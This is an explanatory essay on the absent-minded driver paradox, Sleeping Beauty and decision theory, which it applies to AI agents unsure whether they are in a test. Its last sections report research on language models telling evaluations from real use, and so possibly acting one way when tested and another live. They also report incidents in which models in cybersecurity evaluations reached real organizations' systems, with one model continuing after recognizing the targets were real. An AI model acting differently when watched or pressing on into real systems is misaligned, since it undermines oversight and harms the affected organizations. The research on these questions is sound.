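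Some kinds of forgetting do not cause this problem. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plans and the dynamically consistent plans are the same if the agent is not absentminded and a second condition holds: whenever two histories in the same information set split at a chance move, the agent passed through the same information sets on both. Such an agent may forget its own actions but never forgets what it learned about chance moves. Without the second condition, an agent can also be content with a plan that is not the best.

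In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study agents whose utility falls as they use more computation, and for whom it can be rational to forget. Under assumptions that Halpern and Pass consider natural, choosing a strategy before the game starts gives the same result as reconsidering it at every information set, even when the agents forget.

### Experiments with people

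It is hard to test whether real people change their minds at the exit, because an experimenter first has to make them forget that they have already chosen. Huck and Müller, who ran the first laboratory version in 2002, suggested that a direct test might require drugging the participants. They instead used pairs of people, each deciding at one exit. This removes the forgetting, and it also means each participant gambles with somebody else's money.

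Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, relied on distraction. They recruited 54 University of Arkansas students in busy places such as the student union and had them play on handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a motorway map with three payoffs, chose to exit or stay, and also had to match a letter to earn ten cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, with the first choice counting for the first exit and the second for the second exit. In a memory test afterwards, the students recognized 7.5 of 14 maps correctly on average, and guessing would have given 7.

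After the memory test, the students made plans for four maps. They had no time limit and made a single choice for both exits. The payoffs on one map were $1, $5 and $2, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to each payoff. On this map, 54% of the students planned to stay but had taken the first exit while distracted. On a second map of the same type, 57% did so.

Two weaknesses in the comparison make these figures weaker support for Piccione and Rubinstein than they appear. First, Levati and colleagues point out that the students had different options at the two stages. Under distraction they could exit once and stay once, but their plans could not mix the two. Second, Deck and Sarangi's own data include a map that paid $2, $5 and $4, where staying is the better choice both for a planner and for someone at an exit who thinks each exit equally likely. Yet 64% took the first exit,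 and only 30% ended up where their plan would have taken them, about as few as on the maps that reproduce the paradox. Deck and Sarangi call this result perplexing. Some of the exiting must have had another cause, perhaps the attraction of the $5.

Levati and colleagues tested 144 students in Jena, who first planned and then acted, with the same options at both stages. For every map, the student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew from it at each exit. The planning stage had 56 maps. The action stage had 72 maps, each shown twice, without time pressure.

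For half of the students, only the large number of similar maps made them forget. Levati and colleagues call this induced absentmindedness, and they estimate that students recognized a repeated map only 2–3% of the time. The other half faced imposed absentmindedness, where the computer randomly decided which of the two choices would count at which exit, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. Within each half, 36 students also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on their guess.

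On all ten payoff combinations of the paradoxical type, and in all four groups of students, the average probability of continuing was lower at the action stage than in the plans. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 35 of the 40 comparisons. Overall, the probability of continuing at the action stage was 69% of the planned probability when absentmindedness was induced, and 85% when it was imposed. Fatigue or a growing habit of exiting can't explain this, because students still continued about 95% of the time on the two maps where continuing was always best.

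For the driver's own payoffs, multiplied by ten, the average probabilities of continuing were

| Group | Plan | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, no guess | 77% | 53% |
| Induced, with guess | 78% | 44% |
| Imposed, no guess | 80% | 76% |
| Imposed, with guess | 74% | 69% |

The best plan is to continue 67% of the time. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, someone who starts from that plan should drop to 33% at an exit, and someone whose belief and choice fit each other should continue 44% of the time. Students made the second choice even if they had exited at the first, but the predictions are the same. The observed drop is large in the induced groups and small in the imposed ones, where it is not significant for the students who made no guess. The imposed groups are probably the cleaner test, because in the induced groups a map that appeared late in the session was more likely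 to be a repeat. Students in those groups therefore had good reason to continue early on and exit later, and many did. The students in the imposed groups had also planned to continue too often, so their change of mind brought them closer to the best plan on average.

The students also probably did not change their minds for the driver's reasons. Those who guessed they were at the second exit were more likely to leave, even in the imposed groups, where the guess was no better than chance. One control map paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end, so the best plan was to exit. On this map, the students planned to continue only 2% of the time but did so 23% of the time at the action stage, although the driver's calculation gives no reason to continue there. Continuing is right only for someone who knows he is at the second exit. Levati and colleagues infer that absentminded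 people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

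## Which ways of reasoning at the moment of action endorse the plan?

The driver wanted to change his plan at the exit because he assumed that his new choice would also apply at any later exit. Aumann and colleagues reject this assumption. They argue, in passages quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". He can coordinate the two choices only in the bar.

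### One exit at a time

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3, and so believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit. He considers a change at this exit only, and expects to follow the plan at the other one. His options are worth

- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Neither option is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper, after discussions with Robert Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. They call this method the modified multiselves approach because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self who controls one action.

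No other plan passes this test. If the driver continues with probability q at the other exit, leaving is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). Continuing is therefore better when q is below 2/3, and leaving is better when q is above 2/3. The plan to continue with probability 4/9 was acceptable to the driver when he could also control later exits, but it fails here because continuing would be worth 2.15 to him and leaving only 1.23.

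Because the two options tie at 2/3, the driver has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than some other probability. He could break the tie by always leaving, and would then end up in the disastrous area on every trip. The calculation therefore shows only that a driver who already expects to follow the plan gains nothing by deviating from it once.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the conflict disappears under this assumption, but they see no compelling reason to make it. Aumann and colleagues had suggested that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control his action at another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein respond by asking what mysterious process convinces him that changing his mind now is a one-off event, and not evidence of what he will do when the same circumstances recur. They find both assumptions intuitive but neither universally valid.

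Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, goes further and proposes never putting two points on the same path into one information set. He models the driver as two agents, either of whom may reach the first exit, and each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike has each continue with probability 2/3. But the game also has one in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2 on average, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit for home. A single driver can't achieve this, which supports Piccione and Rubinstein's complaint that Gilboa has replaced the problem with a different one.

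### Sleeping Beauty and two rules for belief

The tie also depends on the driver being 3/5 sure that he is at the first exit. If he were 2/3 sure, continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would drop the plan and always continue. To know whether he should endorse the plan, we need a rule for self-locating belief, which is his belief about where he is within a history.

Philosophers mostly discuss such rules in terms of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, since she already knew that she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing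 new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since if she went through the experiment many times, only a third of all her awakenings would follow heads.

Tewolde and colleagues state both rules in a form that applies to any tree. Let P(h) be the probability, under the agent's plan, of reaching point h. Generalized thirding gives each point in an information set I a probability proportional to this number:

P(I am at h | I) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summing over all points h′ in I

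The denominator is the expected number of visits to I, so it may exceed 1. For the first exit, this gives 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5, the belief the driver has held so far. Each of Beauty's three possible awakenings occurs with probability 1/2, so she gives each a probability of 1/3.

Generalized double halving starts with whole histories. Let P(z) be the probability of a complete history z that passes through I, let n(z) be the number of times it does so, and let P(I) be the probability of reaching I at all. Then, for each point of z that lies in I,

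P(z is the true history and I am at this point | I) = [P(z) / P(I)] × [1 / n(z)]

On the driver's best plan, he ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. The histories that end at home and at the motel each contain two exits, so the rule assigns half of their probability to the first exit. He therefore believes with probability 1/3 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Under the same rule, Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two awakenings after tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, she still gives 1/2 to heads. The rule's name contains the word "double" because she gives heads 1/2 both before and after learning the day.

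Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both rules in 1997, three years before Elga's article, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency". They used thirding but had no firm view on which rule is right. The rules differ only for absentminded agents, because for all other agents every n(z) is 1.

### Four combinations

The agent also needs a view about what its choice affects. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it evaluates an action by what the action causes and holds all its other decisions fixed, including those it makes with the same information. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it conditions on taking the action, so it infers that it takes the same action whenever it faces the same choice with the same information, in the past or the future.

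Combining the two theories with the two belief rules gives four drivers. For each CDT driver, the table shows the only probability of continuing that he would not want to change once he is at an exit. For each EDT driver, it shows the probability he would choose there.

| Theory and belief rule | Probability of continuing | Value as judged in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
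| CDT, double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT, thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| EDT, double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving both endorse the plan, whatever the driver's payoffs. More generally, in any decision problem with one player, every ex ante optimal plan is an equilibrium for each of these combinations. This means that at every information set the agent reaches, it finds no action better than the planned one by its own theory and beliefs, given that it expects to follow the plan otherwise.

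Piccione and Rubinstein proved the result for CDT in 1997. Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that the same two combinations protect Beauty against bets that guarantee a loss. Jessica Taylor and Caspar Oesterheld later gave short arguments for the two general results that make it clearer why each belief rule needs its own decision theory.

Taylor's argument is in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT, or updateless decision theory, here means simply following the plan that is best from the start, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, amounts to thirding. Take an optimal plan and an information set, and suppose that the agent shifts a small probability ε there from action b to action a. It reaches each point h in the set with probability P(h). Let Q(h, a) be the expected utility of taking a at h and following the plan afterwards. The shift changes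 the value of the whole plan by approximately

ε × Σ P(h) × [Q(h, a) − Q(h, b)]

This leaves out runs in which the shift changes the agent's action at two points, but their probability is of order ε², which is negligible for small ε. The weights P(h) are proportional to the thirder's beliefs. So if a causal thirder preferred a to b, the sum would be positive, and a slightly changed plan would be better than the optimal one, which is impossible.

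For the driver, shifting probability from leaving to continuing gains 4 − 3p at the first exit, which he reaches with probability 1, and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. Weighted by these probabilities, the changes sum to 4 − 6p, the slope of the curve he maximized in the bar. So although a causal agent considers changing only one action, it correctly evaluates a small change in its rule, because the effect of a small change everywhere is the sum of the effects of changing each action separately.

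Oesterheld's argument, in a comment on Taylor's post, works by cancellation. An evidential agent considers following a new rule at every point of I. A history that passes through I three times appears three times in its calculation, once for each place where the agent might be. Double halving gives each appearance a third of the history's probability, so the history's total weight is the same as if it had appeared once. The expected utility of the new rule is therefore

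Σ P(z | new rule) × u(z) / P(I), summing over all histories z that pass through I

What the agent does at I can't affect whether it gets there, so P(I) is the same for every rule. It also can't affect histories that miss I. The agent therefore ranks the rules as would a planner considering changes only to what the agent does at I. For the driver, P(I) is 1 and the formula is again 4p − 3p². He values the trip at 4/3 both in the bar and at the exit, so at an exit he no longer refuses the price he thought fair beforehand.

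### Equilibria that are bad plans

Although every optimal plan is an equilibrium, some equilibria are not optimal. Suppose the driver gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 if he passes both. His best plan is always to continue, which gets him 2. But suppose he plans always to leave. When he comes to an exit, he is certain it is the first. If he continues just this once, he expects to leave at the next exit and get 0, whereas leaving now gets him 1. A causal thirder therefore sticks to always leaving.

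In this version, continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p². The curve falls before it rises, so a driver who always leaves cannot gain from a small change, and Taylor's argument concerns only small changes. The worst plan is p = 1/4, which is worth 7/8. The curve is flat there, so a causal thirder who follows this plan is also content with it.

An evidential driver does better, because he compares always leaving with always continuing and picks the latter. But an evidential agent can still keep to a worse plan when it has to coordinate choices made with different information. Take again the agent that forgets where it sent the first half of a file. Suppose storing the whole file on server A is worth 1, storing it on server B is worth 2, and splitting it is worth nothing. If the plan is to use A for both halves, changing either choice alone would split the file. The agent has no reason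 to think that it would change both choices together unless it regards the two decisions as similar. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss an example of this kind.

Tewolde and colleagues show that every optimal plan is an equilibrium for EDT with double halving, and that every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with thirding, but neither statement holds in reverse. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 5 only by choosing left and then right at two points that it can't tell apart. Its best plan is to toss a coin each time, which earns 5/4 on average. If it instead plans always to take a third action that earns nothing, an agent using CDT with thirding stays with that plan, because changing its action at only one point never earns the 5. An EDT agent would switch to the coin.

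An agent that looks only for an equilibrium at the moment of action may find the best plan or a poor one. Coordination is therefore a separate task, which the agent has to do before it starts or by a method it knows it will also use later.

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the multiselves approach to games with several forgetful players. It proves that every finite game has a multiselves equilibrium, although a game with forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium if they randomize step by step. Agreement with the plan requires each decision point to belong to exactly one information set. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this requirement and constructs a case in which the driver, after deliberating at the exit, would depart from the best plan.

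### Betting against Beauty

One way to test the combinations is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed a weakness of double halving in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. If Beauty used double halving, she would accept a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. But after tails she accepts it twice, so she either wins $1.10 or loses $2, with equal probability.

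The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock turned this into a certain loss in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer considers all these bets fair. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall either way.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, reports the standard defence of halfing, which is that the Dutch book works only against a causal halfer. An evidential halfer knows that if she buys the bet now, she also buys it on any other awakening. She would win 10 after heads and lose 20 in total after tails, so she declines. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) also defends halfing in this way and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

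Briggs's proof generalizes this defence. Let C(W) be the probability that a halfer gives to a possible world W, N(W) the number of times Beauty wakes there, and X(W) what the bet earns each time. Both of the protected combinations accept the bet if

Σ C(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

The causal thirder's formula includes N(W), the number of awakenings in world W, because she gives more probability to worlds with more awakenings. The evidential halfer's formula includes it because she expects to win or lose the bet once per awakening. The causal halfer's formula leaves N(W) out. The evidential thirder's formula counts it twice, and Briggs gives a Dutch book against her as well.

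As Conitzer points out, the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. He constructs a case in which she does not. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering Monday. One coin makes her room white or black on Monday. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin chose grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin chose "opposite". If she accepts everything, she earns

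| Monday, Tuesday | Bet beforehand | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |

The first bet, made beforehand, has an expected gain of 1, so anyone would take it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences contain a white room, exactly once each, so halfers and thirders agree that each of the three has probability 1/3. A causal agent expects the second bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than it costs, and declines. An evidential agent thinks that if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black one, since her situation there is the same in every respect that matters. She calculates an expected gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She also accepts in a black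 room by the same reasoning, so she loses 2 overall whatever happens.

Always taking the second bet has an expected loss of 3, so she should have refused it. She goes wrong by combining what she sees with what her action indicates about other rooms. Seeing a white room rules out the sequence "black, grey", which is the only one in which accepting in a black room would lose money. She still counts the gains from accepting in black rooms, but not the losses.

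Evidential agents could avoid the problem by treating their choice as evidence only about points with exactly the same information. Oesterheld acknowledges that his argument relies on this restriction, and Tewolde and colleagues build it into their definition. Conitzer finds it implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference. Beauty might even know from a brain scan that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions, and the restriction would have to hold despite this excellent evidence against it.

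Oesterheld suggests another solution, in which the agent identifies with everything perfectly correlated with it. Beauty would then not rule out the sequence "black, grey" when she sees a white room, and would presumably refuse the second bet. But she would also give up part of what she has just learned about where she is.

A defender of EDT might instead deny that losing to a bookie shows irrationality. This is a good reply if the bookie knows more than Beauty does. Hitchcock also describes a book against thirders, but it works only if the bookie makes his second offer on Monday and not on Tuesday, and a Beauty who knew this would infer the day from the offer. Conitzer's bookie doesn't need to know more than Beauty. He could sleep and forget along with her, and explain his whole scheme to her in advance, and she would still lose. Memory loss isn't essential either, because in another version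 two people with identical psychologies wake in separate rooms, bet from a joint account, and lose in the same way. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, since nobody has shown that a group which loses money like this must be irrational.

### Are the beliefs chosen to fit the answer?

If thirding is right under one theory and double halving under another, we can seem to be choosing beliefs to suit the plan rather than because they are true. As Conitzer describes it, a causal thirder would say that the evidential halfer overcounts the effects of her action and gives too little probability to worlds with many awakenings, and that these two mistakes happen to cancel in simple cases. In the comments on Taylor's post, Oesterheld himself calls it mathematical "nonsense" to divide a history's probability among its points only to add the parts up again. He writes that the only purpose of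 doing this is to give evidential agents the self-locating beliefs we traditionally expect them to have.

Thirding has some support independent of the plan, because it matches long-run frequencies. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, give an example where this matters. A passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at the start and another if he reaches a second point. Each ticket pays $100 if he ends up at C. He reaches the second point half the time, and from there he reaches C half the time. The first ticket wins a quarter of the time and loses $5 on average, while the second wins half the time and gains $20 on average. If he can't tell the two points apart and always buys, he gains an average of −5 + 1/2 × 20 = $5 per journey. A thirder correctly buys without considering his other purchase, because he gives the ticket a 1/3 chance of winning and values it at about $33.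 A causal halfer values it at $25 and refuses.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that a causal thirder earns as much as possible on average in all "additive" problems, where each choice contributes its own separate amount to the total and no choice affects what the agent sees later. A causal halfer can earn less. If Beauty gets 3 for choosing left after heads and 2 for choosing right each time after tails, a causal halfer chooses left and earns 1.5 on average, although always choosing right would earn 2. Evidential thirders can also choose badly. If left pays 5 instead of 3, it becomes the better choice, but they still choose right.

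Yet Conitzer warns against inferring the right beliefs from such results, and gives an example in which obviously wrong beliefs earn more. Beauty wakes three times and chooses left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never chooses right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times. Assume that she is a causal agent who believes her other two choices match. Choosing right then gets her $300 instead of $200 if the other two are left, and $100 instead of nothing if they are right. So she chooses right every time and gets $100, although always choosing left would have given her $200.

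Now suppose a biased coin gives Beauty a 99% chance of playing this game and a 1% chance of simply getting $100 each time she chooses left. If she knows the odds, she still always chooses right and earns $99 on average. If she swaps the two probabilities, she always chooses left and earns $201 on average. Nobody would conclude that her mistaken belief is correct, because it only compensates for her failure to coordinate with herself. A halfer can also reply that, once awake, Beauty should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if she would have planned something else. Agreement with the plan is therefore a good reason to build an agent with one of the two matching combinations, but only weak evidence about what Beauty should believe.

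### Identical decisions and the need for chance

In Conitzer's three-awakenings example, a causal agent rejects always choosing left. This is consistent with the result for CDT, because always choosing left is the best plan only for an agent that cannot randomize. If Beauty can randomize independently at each awakening, her best plan is to choose right with probability r ≈ 0.146, which is worth about $221. When she expects to follow this plan at her other awakenings, left and right are both worth about $221 to her, so she has no reason to depart from it. Always choosing right is also an equilibrium, but it is worth much less.

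CDT with thirding also rejects the plan of a driver who cannot randomize, which is never to leave, as in the original paradox. Taylor's argument doesn't apply to him, because it requires an agent who can shift a small amount of probability from one action to another. Oesterheld's argument doesn't require this. An evidential driver compares leaving at every exit, which is worth 0, with continuing at every exit, which is worth 1, so he keeps to the plan.

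Whether the driver randomizes affects whether it makes sense to hold his other choices fixed. If he tosses a fresh coin at each exit, the outcome at one is independent of the outcome at the other, and he can imagine doing something different just once. If his choice follows from his reasoning without chance, the same reasoning at an identical exit leads to the same choice, so he cannot choose differently just once. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox appears in full strength in exactly this case, and they note that it is not at all obvious that an agent will have a way to randomize.

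## What should an agent do when it may be in a test or a simulation?

Developers usually test a program many times before they rely on it. If a test resembles real use closely enough, the program cannot tell whether it is being tested, even if it knows how many tests there will be. This is self-locating uncertainty, like Sleeping Beauty's when she wakes. The program reasons from the same input in every run it cannot tell apart, so the same plan applies to all of them.

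### Ten rehearsals or one live run

Suppose the developers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they run the agent ten times as a rehearsal. If it lands tails, they run it once on a live system. The input is always the same, and no run leaves a trace for the next. Each time, the agent can be cautious, which gains and loses nothing, or it can take a bold action, which gains 1 in a rehearsal and loses 15 in the live run. The plan of always acting boldly is worth

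U(bold) = 1/2 × 10 × 1 − 1/2 × 15 = −2.5

so the agent should plan to be cautious. If the live loss is only 5, the same plan is worth +2.5, and the agent should be bold.

Now suppose the agent deliberates during a run. On average there are 5 rehearsals and 0.5 live runs, so a thirder assigns probability 1/11 to the current run being live. A double halver assigns probability 1/2. The table shows the value of the bold action under each combination of decision theory and belief rule.

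| Theory and belief rule | Live loss of 15 | Live loss of 5 | Acts boldly if the live loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirding | −0.45 | +0.45 | 10 |
| EDT, double halving | −2.5 | +2.5 | 10 |
| CDT, double halving | −7 | −2 | 1 |
| EDT, thirding | +7.7 | +8.6 | 100 |

The bold plan is worth adopting if the live loss is below 10, and the first two combinations get this right. As with Beauty's bets, EDT with thirding counts the rehearsals twice, so it accepts the bold action even at a live loss of 15. CDT with double halving ignores how many rehearsals there are, so it rejects the bold plan even at a live loss of 5.

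The disagreement comes from the coin. If the developers always hold ten rehearsals and then one live run, every history contains the same eleven runs, and both belief rules give a probability of 1/11 that the current run is live. An agent using any of the four combinations then refuses the bold action if the loss is 15 and accepts it if the loss is 5.

In the version with the coin, a causal thirder is 91% sure that it is in a rehearsal and is still right to be cautious. For this agent, a bold action that gains g in a rehearsal and loses L in a live run is worth taking only if

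P(live) < g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 15, the limit is 1/16, and 1/11 is above it. With a live loss of 1,000, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure that it was in a rehearsal before acting as if it were in one. A low probability of being live is therefore not enough to decide what the agent should do. If nothing that happens in a rehearsal matters to the agent, g is zero, and it should act as if it were live however many rehearsals there are.

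### Newcomb's problem

An agent's choice in a rehearsal often matters because it affects the live run. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, can be read this way. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes. Taking only the opaque box is the best plan, judged by what an agent who follows it can expect.

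The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal are among those who have suggested that the predictor might work by simulating the agent. An agent in front of the boxes should then give some probability to being the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the case in which this probability is 1/2. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. So taking one box is ahead by

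0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and a causal agent takes one box. Because the stakes are so unequal, it would do so even if it thought the chance of being the simulation was only slightly above 1 in 1,001.

The dispute about beliefs returns when the predictor is less reliable. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives it 1/4.

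With $1,000 in the transparent box, the causal thirder and the causal halfer both take one box. If it holds $400,000 instead, taking one box is still worth $750,000, and taking both is now worth $650,000. The causal thirder calculates the difference between taking one box and taking both as 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, and so takes one box. The causal halfer calculates the same difference as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, and so takes both.

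### When nobody runs a simulation

A predictor might instead rely on a personality test, or on the behaviour of similar agents. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal agent could still reach the best plan by reasoning as if it might be part of the prediction. One argument for this is that an agent should decide whether to identify with something based only on how that thing behaves. If a prediction is certain to match what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself.

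Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason alike. Each can cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora chooses twice, because a drug makes her forget the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so each time with probability

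F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Although nobody in the story simulates anybody, F is exactly what would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times before each choice and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of the simulations did, and with probability 1/6 did the opposite. This model has six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder gives probability 1/7 to being the real one.

Her best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, and a causal thirder who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. She would also have no reason to deviate if she expected always to defect, which is worth 2.08, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst possible plan. Adjusted beliefs thus allow a causal agent to endorse the best plan but don't lead her to it, as with the driver's bad equilibria.

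The beliefs are also partly arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can always add a simulation whose result the predictor ignores. If Theodora runs four simulations and ignores one, Dorothea's probability of being simulated rises from 6/7 to 8/9, but she still endorses the same plans. The number of simulations is a fact about the world if they really exist, but they may be only a way of modelling similarity. In that case, it is hard to see these probabilities as what Dorothea really believes about where she is.

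An exact simulation model exists only if F is a certain kind of polynomial. For other cases, Cooper and colleagues define "generalised generalised thirding", which replaces the number of simulations with a weight for how strongly each part of the environment responds to a small change in the agent's plan. If this response is smooth (differentiable), every ex ante optimal plan is an equilibrium for CDT with these beliefs. This holds because no small change can improve an optimal plan, which is also the basis of Taylor's argument for ordinary thirding.

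The method can fail if the dependence jumps, as when a predictor rewards an agent that is certain to take one box but not one that does so with probability 0.999. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one problem with such jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make a causal agent endorse the best plan. "Reasonable" means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, expects its action to make the same action by that copy more likely, and gives no probability to situations that cannot arise. The method also requires fresh randomness for every choice, so the guarantee would not hold if a single coin toss settled both of Theodora's choices.

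Small differences between copies can also lead CDT to reject the best plan. Suppose the twins in a twin dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, so each can see which twin she is. If she gives no probability to being the other, CDT may reject the best plan, even though the shoes have no influence on how either twin reasons. A program is in the same position when a test differs from live use in some trivial detail.

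### Can language models tell a test from real use?

Researchers have measured whether models can tell evaluations from real use mainly by showing them a record of an interaction and asking which it came from. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, 413 of them from evaluations. It scored each model by how often the model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%.

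Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. Asking the question may suggest the idea of a test to the model, although this does not affect their measure if it raises all ratings equally. A model could also answer dishonestly, which they did not test. The ratings depend partly on the source of the record. Every model they compared rated conversations with one of Anthropic's Claude models as the least test-like.

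In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 produce replies in several standard evaluations and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A second copy of the model, in a fresh context, judged whether each transcript came from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in each type of evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

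A detector this good can still be a poor guide for a model that is nearly always in real use. Suppose one run in a thousand is a test, and the detector flags 99% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations. When it flags a run, the probability that the run is a test is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0538) ≈ 0.018

so more than 98% of the flagged runs are real. Williams and colleagues found that the false alarms came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

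Models mention that they may be in a test much less often when nobody asks. A monitor that read GPT-5.2's reasoning found explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 1.2% of runs in one group of such tests and 26.8% in another. In real conversations the rate was 0.018%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports even less for six models with public weights. On prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of such awareness, and at most 0.2% contained a clear one. These rates count only what a model writes, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

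Williams and colleagues also tried to make tests harder to recognize. They took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the model write the next reply. On all their measures of awareness, the rates in these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This brings tests and live runs closer to sharing an information set in the tree. An agent that can tell them apart may follow one plan in tests and another live, and the tests would then provide little evidence about its live behaviour.

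In longer tasks, a model may describe its surroundings as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave eight models 100 invented security exercises with simulated surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in under 10%. All except Astra stated more often that the online services they reached were real than that they were simulated, and the two claims often appeared at different points of the same run.

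### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In 2026 several agents were told they were in a simulation but could reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's July review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of the runs, the earliest from April, its models had gained access to systems of three real organizations or had tried to reach their goal through such systems. The prompts had described the setting as simulated, with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open.

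Three models were involved, and their written reasoning differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
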